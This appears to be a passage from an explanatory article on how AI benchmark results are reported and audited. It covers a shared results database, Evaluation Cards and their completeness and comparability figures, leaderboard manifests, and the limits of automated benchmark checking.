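| Results | Metric, score, whether higher is better, uncertainty |
| Individual tasks (optional) | Prompts, replies, tool calls, scores and token counts |

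Converters produce this information automatically from the logs of three widely used evaluation programs (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI). Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

In May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. More than 70% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% identify the platform that ran the model. Counted by individual result, only 2% identify the platform, because some of the largest sources never do.

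Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept incomplete records because a strict format would exclude most existing results. One drawback for agent scores is that a record for a hosted model can be valid without showing when anyone queried the model, because the format requires the date the record was created but makes the date of the run optional.

The most useful part of the format is the optional one on individual tasks. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with HELM's published records. On one reasoning benchmark, the published replies from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, but the model produced text in the rerun. Readers who saw only the published percentage would have attributed the zero to the model.

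### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these run records with information about benchmarks and models. A language model drafts the benchmark descriptions from papers and repositories, and the facts about models come from public catalogues. The team based its reporting framework on 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators and policy specialists about what they needed. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary.

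By June 2026 the cards covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Each card gives four signals:

| Signal | What it needs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature and token limit; for agents also the evaluation plan and limits | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one field |
| Completeness | 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, scoring and limitations | The median benchmark fills 10.7% |
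| Provenance | Who reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark have a single reporting party |
| Comparability | At least two reports of the same result, with settings | In 94 of 181 groups with several organisations, scores differ by more than the 5% threshold |

For agentic benchmarks, the plan and limits are missing in every case. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the developers' records had none of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, while the outsiders' records had 16.6% filled in.

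These numbers describe what reached the database, which may be much less than what authors published. The median completeness of 10.7% is three fields out of 28, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a drafted description when the team took its count. In the profile for GPT-5, benchmarks with a description are 93% complete and those without one are 11% complete. The median is therefore low mostly because nobody had run the drafting software on two-thirds of the benchmarks. The 100% gap for agents could have a similar cause, since the software can't extract a plan or limits from a leaderboard that lists only scores.

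The comparability signal depends on matching model and benchmark names correctly. In a check of 200 of each, the software matched 98.3% of model names but only 77.4% of benchmark names. In one reported disagreement, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may well have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that wrong matches can create false disagreements or hide real ones.

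The reproducibility signal also requires much less than a run manifest. A result can pass without a seed or a container digest, so it may still be impossible to repeat.

### What a leaderboard could require

Leaderboard maintainers can act before any of these formats becomes standard. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that maintainers accept a manifest with each submission, check it automatically, and show beside the score which fields the submitter disclosed. Maintainers could also group entries that share a benchmark version and harness, so that readers can see which scores are comparable. These steps don't require running a model or getting AI companies to agree.

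The database of Batzner and colleagues already has a bot that checks new submissions for missing required fields, wrong data types and missing files, and warns about likely duplicates.

Maintainers could also refuse submissions without a valid manifest. Rejecting an incomplete record from a public database loses information, but leaderboard maintainers can request the missing field before they list the score. Validation checks only the manifest's form, but maintainers who also collect rollout records could compare a sample of them with the manifest, for example to see whether an agent exceeded its declared step limit.

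### Can software judge the task?

The case for automation depends on authors leaving details out because nobody asked for them. The twelve-paper audit shows what authors left out, but not why, and some may have done so deliberately. Moghadasi and Ghaderi themselves speculate that reporting cost makes results look more expensive than authors would like, and a better template wouldn't remove that motive. Comparing what teams publish before and after their harness starts writing manifests would test whether automation helps, but none of these studies did this.

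Advocates of human review object that complete fields don't make a benchmark valid. If a benchmark meant to measure customer service contains only refund requests, the harness could record every setting and repeated runs could give the same score, but the results wouldn't show how the agent handles a complaint. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically covering too little of the ability it is meant to measure. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that reliability is much easier to measure than validity, and that researchers can often only argue for validity conceptually.

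*Measuring what Matters* distinguishes several kinds of validity, and this objection applies to some more than others. Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, and someone who knows the work has to judge whether they do. Convergent validity means that scores rise and fall with those on tests of similar abilities. Software can calculate this correlation, and a shared database of results makes that easier.

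Software can also detect narrower faults in a task, such as instructions that omit something the tests require. Wang and colleagues' agent flagged two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had singled out as unfair, without having seen OpenAI's explanation. But the study excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, so its results don't show how well such an agent would assess the quality of a business report, for example.

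Human judgement is also fallible. The graders in the scanner study often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation, and the scanners pointed them to some flaws they would have struggled to find unaided. The most sensible division of work is for software to record settings and search for suspicious cases, and for people to decide which cases matter and whether the tasks represent the ability they are meant to measure. Mohl and colleagues also recommend using scanners to supplement human review.

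### Small teams, rival formats and forms for show

Reuel and colleagues object to manual forms because they take a lot of effort, repeat work authors have done elsewhere, and have a poor record of adoption. The forms are a greater burden for a university group with two students than for a large company. Automation lowers the cost considerably. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. The auditing software, BenchGuard, matched 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified in those tasks. Wang and colleagues report 54% for BenchGuard with its best single model on the same benchmark, so the 83.3% figure presumably combines several models.

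The price doesn't include the time needed to check the findings. At the false-alarm rates in the scanner study, a small team might have to dismiss one or two flags for every real problem, or five or six when scanning for failing tools. The team could start with the manifest, which creates no such work, and scan only for the flaws most likely to inflate its scores.

Competing standards are a fair worry. Reuel and colleagues compare their cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, including one called EvalCards. They propose building on existing records instead of asking authors for new ones, and their cards take run data from the format of Batzner and colleagues. But a converter can't supply information that the original record lacks, which could include the run date, a field in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest. Reuel and colleagues also concede that a successful common layer could crowd out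 better alternatives. Anyone can propose changes to theirs, which they call a partial remedy.

Finally, developers may fill in fields to look good. Reuel and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They don't award grades or set a pass mark, but they admit they can't prevent people from reading the score that way.

A language model is a weak safeguard for checking the completed form, since the NeurIPS checklist assistant became more lenient when justifications contained invented details. Fields that the harness writes are harder to embellish by accident, but an author who controls the harness can edit them. To catch such edits, outsiders need to compare the fields with other evidence, such as the saved rollouts in a rollout card or a rerun of a few tasks.
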